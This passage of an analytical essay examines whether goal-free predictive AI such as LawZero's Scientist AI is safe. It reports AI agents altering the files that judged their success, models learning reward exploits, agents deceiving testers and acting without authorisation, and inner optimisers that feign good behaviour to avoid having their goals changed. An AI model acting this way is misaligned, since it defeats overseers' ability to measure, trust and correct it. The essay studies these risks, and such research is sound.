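It is unclear how much agency customers would want. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes a system that maximises some quantity, and so takes any effective opportunity to increase it, from a "weak pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome in familiar conditions without looking for strange new ways to get there. A household robot made of a huge number of if-then reflexes might tidy a house reliably without having any reflex that leads it to redesign itself. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If maximisers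 do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy systems with much less agency. Grace concedes that they would probably still buy more agency than is good for society, since some of the damage falls on others.

She also described an economy in which buyers mainly want systems like the early GPT models, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. The industry of 2026 looks little like that. Her point about degree still holds, since a firm that buys an agent to repair software does not want one that will do anything to repair it. It is unclear whether developers can control an agent's goal-directedness that precisely.

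*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI could become an agent without market pressure. Someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than all the others, so the tool may rank running the AI as an agent as the best plan. It doesn't need a goal of its own to do this. The owner can refuse, but would then have to accept a plan that the tool rates as worse.

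LawZero's researchers accept that a competitive system may have to search, use tools and gather information. Their answer is that it can do so while the part that learns remains a predictor. Bengio and colleagues put the agency in the scaffold around the Predictor, or leave it to people. In its simplest form, such an agent needs one line of code, which picks the action *a* with the highest value of

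*Q*(*G* | the system does *a*),

where *G* is the goal. Anyone who audits the code can read *G*, whereas a goal inside a trained network may be invisible. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to call tools to reduce its error on the current question, but the Predictor must not learn from what its calls bring about. Any learned component that selects the calls must count better prediction as success. Observations from after deployment can enter the data for a later training run, so the design could keep some of the advantage of well-chosen experiments, though with a slower cycle.

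Being able to read the goal is an improvement, but it does not make the plan readable. The best plan for a harmless-looking *G* could include steps that nobody would approve, and the guardrail would have to catch them. A competitor could also write the same line of code and leave out the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent to other work. Their reply shows that useful agency need not be hidden, but it does not reduce the pressure to add more.

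### Training produces goals nobody asked for

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained how a goal might appear even if nobody adds one. During training, an algorithm searches for weights that make a network's outputs score well. The resulting network may itself search, comparing possible outputs against some internal standard and choosing the best. Such a network is an inner optimiser (the paper's term is "mesa-optimiser"). Its internal standard may differ from the training objective, because training measures only the network's performance on the training examples.

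In the paper's example, an agent earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward whether it had learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects in red, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The paper's most worrying case is an inner optimiser that understands it is being trained and has a goal that extends beyond training. It would have a reason to score well until training ended, so that nobody changed its goal.

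Hubinger and colleagues thought varied tasks would favour inner search, because a compact search procedure can replace many separate stored responses. A superintelligent predictor would face about the most varied task there is, and may well need to search, for instance to predict a chess grandmaster's next move. This search is harmless if it only finds the move the grandmaster is likely to play, but becomes dangerous if it selects predictions based on what they will cause.

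Bengio and colleagues reply that their training gives such a standard no advantage. The dataset is fixed, so a Predictor gains nothing during training by manipulating future data. It also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long scheme harder. A harmful inner optimiser would still have to make many coordinated errors, and their safety theorem treats those errors the same way whatever their cause. They concede that an inner optimiser might hide in parts of the network that the Explainer cannot put into words. This gap is serious because a single hidden goal could cause all the errors.

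Current systems offer some evidence about how unintended goals arise. According to Bengio, a system trained on rewards keeps behaving after training as if the rewards were still coming. He says it "seeks" things as a plant seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness. The rewards only roughly match what developers want. A model can win a rater's approval by flattering or misleading them, which is why models trained on approval often tell users what they want to hear. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system may come to protect itself even though nobody rewarded it for that. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to get worse unless developers change how they train models.

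According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), Bengio links some of this to Goodhart's law, which holds that once people turn a measure into a target, it may stop measuring what they cared about. The problem is worst when a system can access the measuring device. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TuttoTech, drawing on a forensic analysis that Bengio cites, reports that the agents had found out how to alter files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded.

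Researchers have also watched such behaviour develop. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a team that trained a range of models by reinforcement learning in environments with loopholes, recording how well each model did the intended task, how often it cheated, and how many training steps it took for a new exploit to become habitual. Exploits appeared spontaneously in almost every case. Where models graded their own work, they found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it, and used it more and more. Where the score was only a stand-in for the real aim, cheating was rewarded from the start.

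Evaluations in Britain provide similar evidence. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation. An opinion column in Newsday quotes an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that deception had "emerged as a byproduct" while an Anthropic model worked on a difficult task. Anthropic had trained the model to be honest, although the test ran without its guardrails. According to the column, every new model the institute had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat.

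This is good evidence that rewards for outcomes produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for. It is not direct evidence about a pure predictor, because all these systems had learned from rewards. IBM's team did include base models, which have not had the usual later training, but their exploits appeared when the team trained them with reinforcement. Cheating also does not prove that a network contains an inner optimiser, because a habit that happened to earn rewards would look much the same.

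One part of Bengio's explanation, that models may pick up human drives by imitating human text, still applies to a system trained only to predict text. Today's agents have been trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so their behaviour alone cannot show how much of it came from each. Researchers could learn more by running the same tests on a model before and after reinforcement learning.

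### A predictor of agents may reproduce them

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, discusses models such as GPT-3, which learned only to predict text. It compares such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things those laws set in motion. Physical laws have no goals, though they govern the movements of animals that do. Similarly, one model can generate a saint or a swindler depending on the prompt, and it would be a mistake to attribute the swindler's goals to the model. But a character can have any goal and be as competent as the model's abilities allow.

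Hubinger and colleagues worked out what this means for a very capable predictor in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Suppose a user wants the answer to a hard research problem, types the title of a brilliant paper dated several decades from now, and lets the model continue. The model will produce the text most likely to follow that title, which depends on who probably wrote the paper. Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance to superintelligent AI existing by then, but estimates that so good a paper is a hundred times likelier in a world that has such AI and leaves the writing to it. The odds that an AI wrote the paper are then about 11 to 1, or 92%. If that AI would have hostile aims, an accurate prediction of its paper would include its manipulations. This danger increases with the quality of the paper the user asks for. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest describing circumstances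 in which people would plausibly have written the text, and not asking for abilities far above human ones.

To estimate whether a blackmailer will write again, a detective has to understand the blackmailer's aims but not share them. If a program generates the blackmailer's next letter and posts it, somebody receives a real threat. Making the estimate and generating the letter may take a program nearly the same work. The outcome depends on what people ask the program and what they do with its answer.

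The Scientist AI is meant to make predictions without speaking as a character. Users ask whether a statement is true and receive a probability instead of a continuation in somebody's voice. But its Predictor can also estimate what a given person would write, and a program that sampled sentences from those estimates would speak as that person. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

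Some critics think LawZero's researchers draw the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. One of them, in an online discussion of the 2025 proposal, questioned its contrast between a chess program, which prefers winning, and a classifier, which has no preference. A classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest, even though the network hasn't changed. The critic also expected a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that flaws in its picture of the world could have the same effect as a persistent goal.

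Others in the discussion replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends mostly on training. A system that learned by trying to raise a company's share price over many years would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Language models that learn from rewards on shorter tasks are less agentic, and a system that learns only to give accurate answers about fixed data is less agentic still. A powerful agent is dangerous because it adapts its outputs to bring about the same result even when people try to prevent it. An accurate answer usually stays the same whatever people plan to do with it, except when it is a prediction that affects whether it comes true.

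This reply is convincing about the network on its own, since the chess classifier does not rate a move more highly because playing it would keep someone following the classifier's ratings. But the critics are right that the complete system steers the game for as long as the program around the classifier keeps running. One critic also worried that a training method that produces less agency may need more computing to reach a given ability, and that the extra computing might produce agency after all. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know which effect would be larger.

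### The cost of doing without agency

Much of the disagreement is about whether a system trained without outcome rewards can match one trained with them. Gwern expects it to fall behind, and expects the gap to grow as tasks become harder. Some defenders of tool AI think that today's agents get most of their intelligence from learning to predict huge fixed datasets, and that reinforcement learning adds comparatively little. AlphaGo supports Gwern's view, but few problems in medicine or politics resemble Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner, and which a computer can easily play millions of times.

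The answer also depends on what counts as an outcome reward. A reward for a correct proof on a fixed list of problems depends only on what the system wrote, whereas a reward for a satisfied customer depends on what happened to the customer. Bengio and colleagues exclude rewards that would give the system a preference about the future, but the Explainer in their Scientist AI learns to propose intermediate statements that improve predictions, much as current models learn to reason step by step. The Scientist AI might therefore gain some of the benefit of reasoning training without its risks. The distinction no longer holds if a system can tamper with the grader, because it could then earn the reward for correctness by changing a file.

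A fair comparison would use two systems with the same raw data, tools and computing budget, counting the computation needed to rewrite the data for the Scientist AI. The Scientist AI would learn to approximate the posterior, and the other system would go through the usual imitation and reinforcement. Testers would compare their forecasts of later events, their answers to problems that people can check, and their performance on long projects such as rewriting a large program or planning a series of experiments. They would also count the hours of human help each system needed, and repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether any gap widened. The shared data would have to exclude solutions by reward-trained agents, because otherwise the Scientist AI might do well by learning from what those agents had discovered through rewards.

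If the Scientist AI kept up on forecasts and checkable problems but fell behind on long projects, it could still serve as a guardrail or a scientific adviser, but companies would still have a reason to build agents for those projects. If it kept up on everything at a similar cost, developers could no longer claim that they need outcome rewards to stay competitive. LawZero has no trained Scientist AI to compare, but it now has more money to build one. Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars on 16 September 2026, according to The Straits Times.

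## The case that its answers alone can be dangerous

Even if somebody builds a superintelligence that remains without goals, and only well-meaning people use it, acting on its answers can cause harm. A plan may achieve exactly what they asked for but ruin something they forgot to mention, and a forecast may bring about the disaster it predicts. Both can happen even if the system doesn't prefer one outcome to another.

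### Plans that pass the test

*Re: Passive AI* (Bostrom, 2005), a mailing list message, quotes an early version of the worry about plans. Michael Wilson had called an oracle "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around", because someone who asks it for a plan lets it reshape the world through whoever carries the plan out. Bostrom worked out the argument in 2014, suggesting that ordinary software may be safe only because it is too weak to find dangerous solutions. Programmers who know how to solve a problem can write down the steps. For harder problems, they can write a formal test of success and have the machine search for a solution that passes. The argument then has four premises.

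1. The test leaves out much of what the user cares about.
2. A sufficiently powerful and general search reaches solutions that no person would have thought of.
3. Some of these solutions pass the test but destroy things it left out, and nothing in the search counts against them.
4. The user carries out the solution that comes back.

In one of Bostrom's examples, even a weak search found a solution its designers had not thought of. Researchers had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but gave it no capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The algorithm found a circuit that passed the test anyway, by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The test had not required the circuit to generate the signal itself.

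That result was harmless, but a more ambitious request leaves more room for harm. A government might ask for the cheapest way to return the carbon dioxide in the air to its pre-industrial level by 2060. The search might return a microbe that absorbs the gas, spreads by itself and keeps absorbing it after 2060. The plan would pass the test because the test doesn't cover what happens after that date. Bostrom calls this kind of result "perverse instantiation". He points out that an oracle can cause it, just as an agent can, because the user who follows the plan takes the actions that an agent would have taken itself.

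The last premise depends on what the system searches for, which Grace discusses in *Superintelligence 16*, a reading guide to Bostrom's argument. A program could look for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if the user carried it out, or for the words that would lead to the most paperclips if the user read them. Suppose one plan would make a million paperclips but sounds so bad that nobody would agree to it, and another would make 10,000 and has a 90% chance of acceptance. A search over plans returns the million-paperclip plan, which the user rejects. A search over words returns the 10,000-paperclip plan, because presenting it yields 9,000 paperclips on average and presenting the other yields none.

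A search over plans therefore gives the system no reason to make a plan look better than it is. People would reject many ruinous plans on sight, so the danger comes from plans whose flaws they miss. Grace also doubts that every powerful tool has to search for plans. A program might instead describe the main consequences of a plan the user already has. Such a program would select outputs for accuracy rather than for what they achieve. LawZero's Predictor is closer to this program than to Bostrom's search, although a scaffold could use the Predictor to rank plans.

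### Bensinger's claim about ambitious plans

Bostrom argued only that a search *can* return a ruinous plan. Rob Bensinger makes a much stronger claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length. He knows only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious aim, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain). He thinks that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone.

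He gives three reasons. First, achieving an aim this difficult usually takes knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, plans are more likely to succeed if they include steps that gather resources and remove threats. Third, people are both a source of resources and a threat, because their bodies, food and water can be used and because they might build a rival AI.

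This is instrumental convergence applied to plans instead of agents. It doesn't require a system with goals, because the plan itself is aimed at what the user requested. He concludes that the danger comes from the task and not from anything special about agents.

Whether most successful plans are lethal depends heavily on how plans are weighted. There are infinitely many possible plans, so their weights can add up to one only if very long plans get very little. Suppose each extra bit of text halves a plan's weight, and a passage about seizing the world's electricity supply is added to a modest plan for emulating a brain. Even if the passage took only 20 bits, less than three typed characters, it would reduce the plan's weight by a factor of about a million. Among successful plans, the longer version could then outweigh the modest one only if it were about a million times as likely to work,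 which is impossible if the modest plan has even a 1 in 100,000 chance of working.

Bensinger could reply that the shortest successful plans would not list their steps. "Build a powerful optimiser and tell it to emulate a brain" is very short, and the optimiser would gather resources without being told to. Instructions to leave people unharmed would then make the plan longer. I find this reply plausible, but Bensinger would be giving up part of the original claim, because the danger would now come from the agent people would build by following the plan. Such a plan would also be one of the easier dangerous plans to recognise, at least if it were written in a language people can read.

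So "most successful plans" has no clear meaning until somebody defends a choice of weights, and Bensinger mentions his only in passing. This doesn't show that most such plans are safe. In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he says that people who expect ruin base that view on many lines of evidence, not on a neat deduction. A weak premise should therefore lower their confidence without necessarily changing their minds.

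A trained system wouldn't draw plans at random, and Bensinger concedes in a note that neither random plans nor human ones approximate what machine learning produces particularly well. He still expects random plans to be the better guide in the ways that matter, because trained systems lack the psychology that all people share. He extends this to systems that learn by imitating people, since a program can model people without resembling them, just as it can model clouds without resembling a cloud. He isn't sure that systems like GPT could ever achieve brain emulation.

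A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favours simple networks rather than picking at random among all those that fit the data. That is a fair correction about networks, but a simple network could still write strange plans. The danger depends on which plans the trained network proposes and how strongly its users select for success.

A model that has learned from human text will mostly draft plans like the ones people write, with budgets and laboratories. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of its drafts for producing a brain emulation look like this, and that one in a million of these would work. The remaining drafts are strange, and one in 100 of them would work. Someone who asks for a single draft will almost certainly get a human-looking plan that fails. But among the drafts that would work, the strange ones outnumber the human-looking ones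 by ten to one, so someone who generates billions of drafts and keeps one that passes a reliable test of success will probably end up with a strange one.

A strange plan isn't necessarily lethal, but people usually trust plans partly because other people thought of them, and they wouldn't have that reason to trust this one. The risk therefore grows with the ambition of the request and the amount of selection behind the answer. It is small for requests such as predicting a protein's shape or proving a lemma, which Bensinger's claim doesn't cover.

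### Checking a plan before carrying it out

People could refuse to carry out any plan until they had checked it. How well this would protect them depends on how common lethal plans are. Suppose a check passes every safe plan and misses one lethal plan in 1,000. In a world like Bensinger's, where perhaps 99% of successful plans are lethal, about 9% of the plans that pass the check are lethal too, so the check is nearly useless. In a milder world where only 1% are lethal, about one in 100,000 of the plans that pass is lethal, so the check works quite well.

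Grace explains in *Superintelligence 15*, her guide to Bostrom's discussion of oracles, why a preview of a plan's results might not help. The future is large and complicated, so the system has to summarise it. The summary will mention a detail that spoils everything only if the system has some indication that the detail might bother people. If the system is wrong about what people value, it can't identify which details to point out.

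This objection is stronger for subtle losses than for mass death. The user of a predictor can ask, without waiting for a summary, for the probability that a million people will die within ten years if somebody carries out the plan. That question covers nearly everything Bensinger fears, and a predictor without goals has no reason to lie about it.

The system could still misjudge a plan's danger. A plan that no person would have thought of is, almost by definition, unlike anything in the data, and LawZero's guarantee against overconfident answers is weakest for unusual questions. If one network both proposes the plan and judges it, the same blind spot could affect both steps. Checking makes it doubtful that well-meaning users would carry out an obviously lethal plan, but it protects much less against a plan whose danger depends on unfamiliar science.

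### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can do harm even if nobody asks for a plan. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, and share price predictions change trading. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

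Economists asked in the 1950s whether a public forecast could still be accurate if people reacted to it. Let *R*(*p*) be the probability of an event once somebody has published the forecast *p*. The forecast is accurate if

*p* = *R*(*p*),

and a value of *p* that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that a fixed point exists whenever *R* is continuous. Herbert Simon's argument for this needs only a pencil. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, then add the diagonal on which the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square has to touch the diagonal.

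The theorem guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several, with very different results. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.02 if the published forecast of failure is below 0.3. If the forecast is 0.3 or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.99 would then both be accurate.

A developer might try to choose between them by their expected squared error. When an event has probability *p* and the forecast is also *p*, this error is

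*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The expected squared error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the reassuring forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. No other forecast has a lower expected error than the alarming one. Selection for accuracy therefore favours the forecast that ruins the bank, even though nothing involved has that goal. Across 1,000 such banks, about 990 would fail if the forecaster always said 0.99, and about 20 if it always said 0.02. An auditor who only compared forecasts with outcomes would find both forecasters perfectly calibrated.

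Squared error tends to be smaller when the outcome is more certain, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the bank's risk in quiet times were 0.005 instead of 0.02, the reassuring forecast would have the smaller error, and selecting for accuracy would protect the bank. So selection for accuracy does harm only where the more predictable outcome is also the worse one. Nobody has shown how often this happens, but a bank run is a realistic example.

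Retraining can lead to the same result without any comparison between forecasters. Suppose a developer starts with a forecast of 0.1 and retrains the model on what happens. About 2% of the banks fail, and the forecast settles at 0.02. If the developer starts with 0.4, nearly all the banks fail, and the forecast settles at 0.99. Perdomo and colleagues use the term "stable point" for a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Here the developer's initial forecast determines which stable point the model reaches, and so whether most of the banks survive.

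In much of the research on performative prediction, the aim is low error after deployment. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can have an error arbitrarily far above the lowest possible one, and studies how to minimise error after deployment directly. Minimising it makes sense for a developer who only wants accurate forecasts, but in the bank's case it would select the forecast of 0.99. LawZero's rule of consequence-invariance forbids this kind of selection, although its system still has to publish something when either of two forecasts would be accurate.

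### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to remove the incentive with a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle produces an answer, a random mechanism occasionally erases it before anyone can read it. An automatic system scores the answer against the outcome only if it was erased. The score therefore never depends on what happens after people read an answer, and the best answer is the one that would be accurate if nobody saw it. For a quantity *F*, that answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given the erasure *E*.

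*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) maps the causal links in this design and confirms that it removes the incentive to influence the world, because what happens in the world where people read the answer doesn't affect the reward. If the bank would fail with probability 0.02 without a forecast, the oracle forecasts 0.02, and the bank is as safe as before.

The design also suits warnings. Suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance if people take no precautions and a 10% chance if they do, and they take precautions only if the published forecast is at least 60%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 90%, so people take precautions and the outbreak probably doesn't happen. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent what was predicted.

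But an oracle with no incentive to cause harm can still cause it by answering. Suppose rumours about the bank are already spreading, and without any forecast it would fail with probability 0.35. The oracle truthfully reports 0.35. That is above 0.3, so depositors panic and the bank fails with probability 0.99. If the oracle had reported 0.02 instead, the bank would have failed with probability 0.02, so that forecast would have been accurate.

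The method also has practical limits. The oracle can learn only from questions that people can settle after its answer is erased unread. If the question is whether a treatment works, people have to test the treatment without having seen the answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which could bring back the self-fulfilling forecast. And the method can't score a plan that people need to carry out, because nobody carries out a plan they haven't read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. This avoids wasting real answers, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

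### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Another approach is to change how forecasts are scored. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives an honest forecaster the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When the forecast does affect it, the rule can fail. Suppose a town's petrol stations run dry with probability 0.2 + 0.5*p* after a forecast of *p*, because worried drivers fill their tanks. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of zero calms the drivers but is still false, because the stations run dry with probability 0.2. Its expected squared error is only 0.2, so the false forecast gets a better expected score than the accurate one.

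*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) discusses ways to avoid this. One is to require that no other forecast would score better against the probability that the published forecast produced. A forecast of zero fails this requirement because it produces a probability of 0.2, and a forecast of 0.2 would have scored better against that probability. Under a strictly proper rule, where only the honest forecast gets the best score, a forecast meets the requirement exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability it produces. The paper also shows that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it.

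These methods restore accuracy without giving the system a preference among fixed points, which Oesterheld and colleagues think could make it safer. They don't help the bank much, because 0.02 and 0.99 are both fixed points. Which forecast people see might depend only on where training started.

Bengio and colleagues make that choice by an explicit rule that people can audit. Their Predictor treats publication as an action, so it can estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 0.02 and if it publishes 0.99. Each of these probabilities has a single correct value under the posterior. The scaffold then looks for forecasts that would still match the estimated probability of failure once published. If it finds several, it applies the rule. A rule that prefers the safer forecast, for example, would publish 0.02. The guardrail would also block 0.99, which raises the log-odds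 of failure by about 8.5 if the bank's risk without a forecast is 0.02.

For the bank this is the best of the remedies, provided that the Predictor can accurately predict how depositors will react. Other cases have no obviously safer forecast. If an election forecast would help whichever candidate it favoured, a forecast of victory for any of them might prove accurate, and any rule for choosing among these forecasts would help decide the election. The scaffold could withhold the forecast, but people may draw conclusions from that too, especially if the system forecasts every other race.

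The outbreak is harder still, because it has no fixed point. Any forecast below 0.6 leads to a 90% chance of an outbreak, and any forecast of 0.6 or more leads to a 10% chance. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the scaffold can publish a forecast that nearly minimises the mismatch. If the mismatch is the difference between the forecast and the resulting probability, it is 0.5 for a forecast of 0.6 but only 0.31 for a forecast of 0.59. The scaffold would publish 0.59 or something just above it, people would take no precautions, and the outbreak would probably follow. The guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, because the risk would be 90% without a forecast too. A rule that put safety ahead of the mismatch would prevent the outbreak, but the scaffold would then be publishing a forecast for its effect on readers, despite calculating that the forecast is false.

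## The case that the danger comes from the people and institutions using it

Well-meaning users can check a superintelligence's answers and hold back if something looks wrong. Other users would want answers that help them do harm, and a system without goals has no reason of its own to refuse to help them. Some researchers therefore think the absence of goals matters less than it seems, because people and institutions can supply their own.

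### A person who supplies the plan

Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe assumes a system that is highly capable, plans towards objectives and understands power. A person and a sufficiently capable machine could meet these conditions together, with the person supplying the planning and the understanding of power.

In Bostrom's best-known example, the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Suppose instead that the system is brilliant at organising production but can't plan strategically or anticipate how people will respond, so a person who wants power does both. That person breaks the campaign into steps the system can carry out, decides what to do at critical moments, hides the project from the authorities, and runs more copies of the system as the campaign succeeds. Everyone else ends up as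 powerless as in Bostrom's example, but under the control of a person rather than an AI.

An intelligence agency could do much the same with a system that excels at hacking and manipulation. The agency's staff would choose the targets and decide when to act and when to hide. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent. The worm had no aims, and the people behind it spent years planning and gathering intelligence.

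Carlsmith was less worried about harm from systems that don't seek power, because such systems won't fight to keep the power they have. That reason doesn't apply when a person directs the system, because the person will fight to keep that power.

An obvious objection is that the person and the system together form an agent that meets all of Carlsmith's conditions, so the argument has only moved the agency from the system to the pair. Defenders of the argument accept this but say that such a pair differs in practice from a system with its own goals. Governments can restrict people's access to a system and prosecute those who abuse it, whereas preventing a network from developing bad goals is an unsolved technical problem. People who direct a machine also leave traces, because they have to give instructions, move money and talk to each other. And one person can direct only a limited number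 of systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to systems that direct themselves.

These differences are smaller for a superintelligence than for a machine that can't plan strategically. A plotter could ask a superintelligence what to do next, how to avoid detection and how to coordinate a thousand copies of it, and would then contribute little more than the wish for power. The plotter would also need fewer accomplices. If each accomplice has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 500 accomplices stays secret less than 1% of the time, but one with five stays secret 95% of the time.

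The argument originally included the claim that very capable systems might arrive well before systems that plan, which would make misuse the more urgent problem. The agents of 2026 make that order look less likely. But the risk of misuse doesn't depend on that order, because someone planning harm can use an obedient agent at least as easily as a system that doesn't plan.

### Persuasion on request

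Taking power without force requires persuading people, and researchers have measured how well current AI systems do this when instructed to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

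The models changed opinions more than any group of people did. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The ordinary workers could win £10, and the other groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. Many of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

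The models' advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the advantage disappeared. Across all groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

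In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control chat, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

Most of these effects faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

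The results fit the idea that users supply the goals, because the researchers chose the side and the models argued for it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every campaign could use the best models, power might go to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. But the experiments can't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be. If speed explains the whole advantage, a more intelligent system that writes equally fast might be only slightly more persuasive. Or it might find arguments that no one has thought of, which these experiments could not test. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas voters can leave a conversation whenever they want.

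### Recipes for ruin

A single person could also do enormous harm without persuading anyone. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap procedure that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist.

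Nielsen begins by observing that useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and medicine, and helped lead to nuclear weapons. Some dangers are almost unimaginable beforehand. Before physicists understood the nucleus, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city. Even in 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which a bomb yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected 6.

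A superintelligence could speed up such discoveries and reduce the skill needed to use them. The risk depends heavily on how many people could follow a recipe. Suppose each person with the necessary skills had a one-in-a-million chance of using the recipe in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody used it within a year would be 0.01% if 100 people had those skills, and 63% if a million did.

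Some people would want to use a superintelligence to kill on a mass scale. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s and whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult made the nerve gas sarin and killed dozens of people in its attacks. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people.

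Developers could train their systems to refuse such people, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. The goal "understand reality as deeply as possible" is clear, and anyone can train a system to pursue it, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies and open-source groups will set different limits from a company selling a chatbot. Removing the restrictions may also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

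Nielsen imagines a superintelligence that can act in the physical world, but his argument also applies to one that only answers questions. LawZero's guardrail is part of the scaffold, so anyone who obtained a copy of the Predictor, for example by stealing it, could run it without the guardrail. Its honest answers would then help an attacker.

One objection is that intelligence isn't the main limit on science. Researchers have to run experiments and observe facts that nobody can deduce, sometimes over many years, so even far more intelligence might help surprisingly little. Nielsen replies that a superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could collect data faster, although new ones would appear. Another objection is that societies usually deal with dangers as they arise, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, and that defenders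 would have superintelligence too. Nielsen thinks societies manage this when danger grows slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He also points out that a simple weapon may have no equally simple defence.

The existence of a recipe for ruin is still a conjecture. Nielsen acknowledges that the conjecture is hard to argue for in detail, because a recipe that people can already describe wouldn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and publishing a convincing one would be reckless. These are good reasons not to give examples, but they leave readers who don't share his intuition with little evidence to change their minds.

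### The laboratory trial

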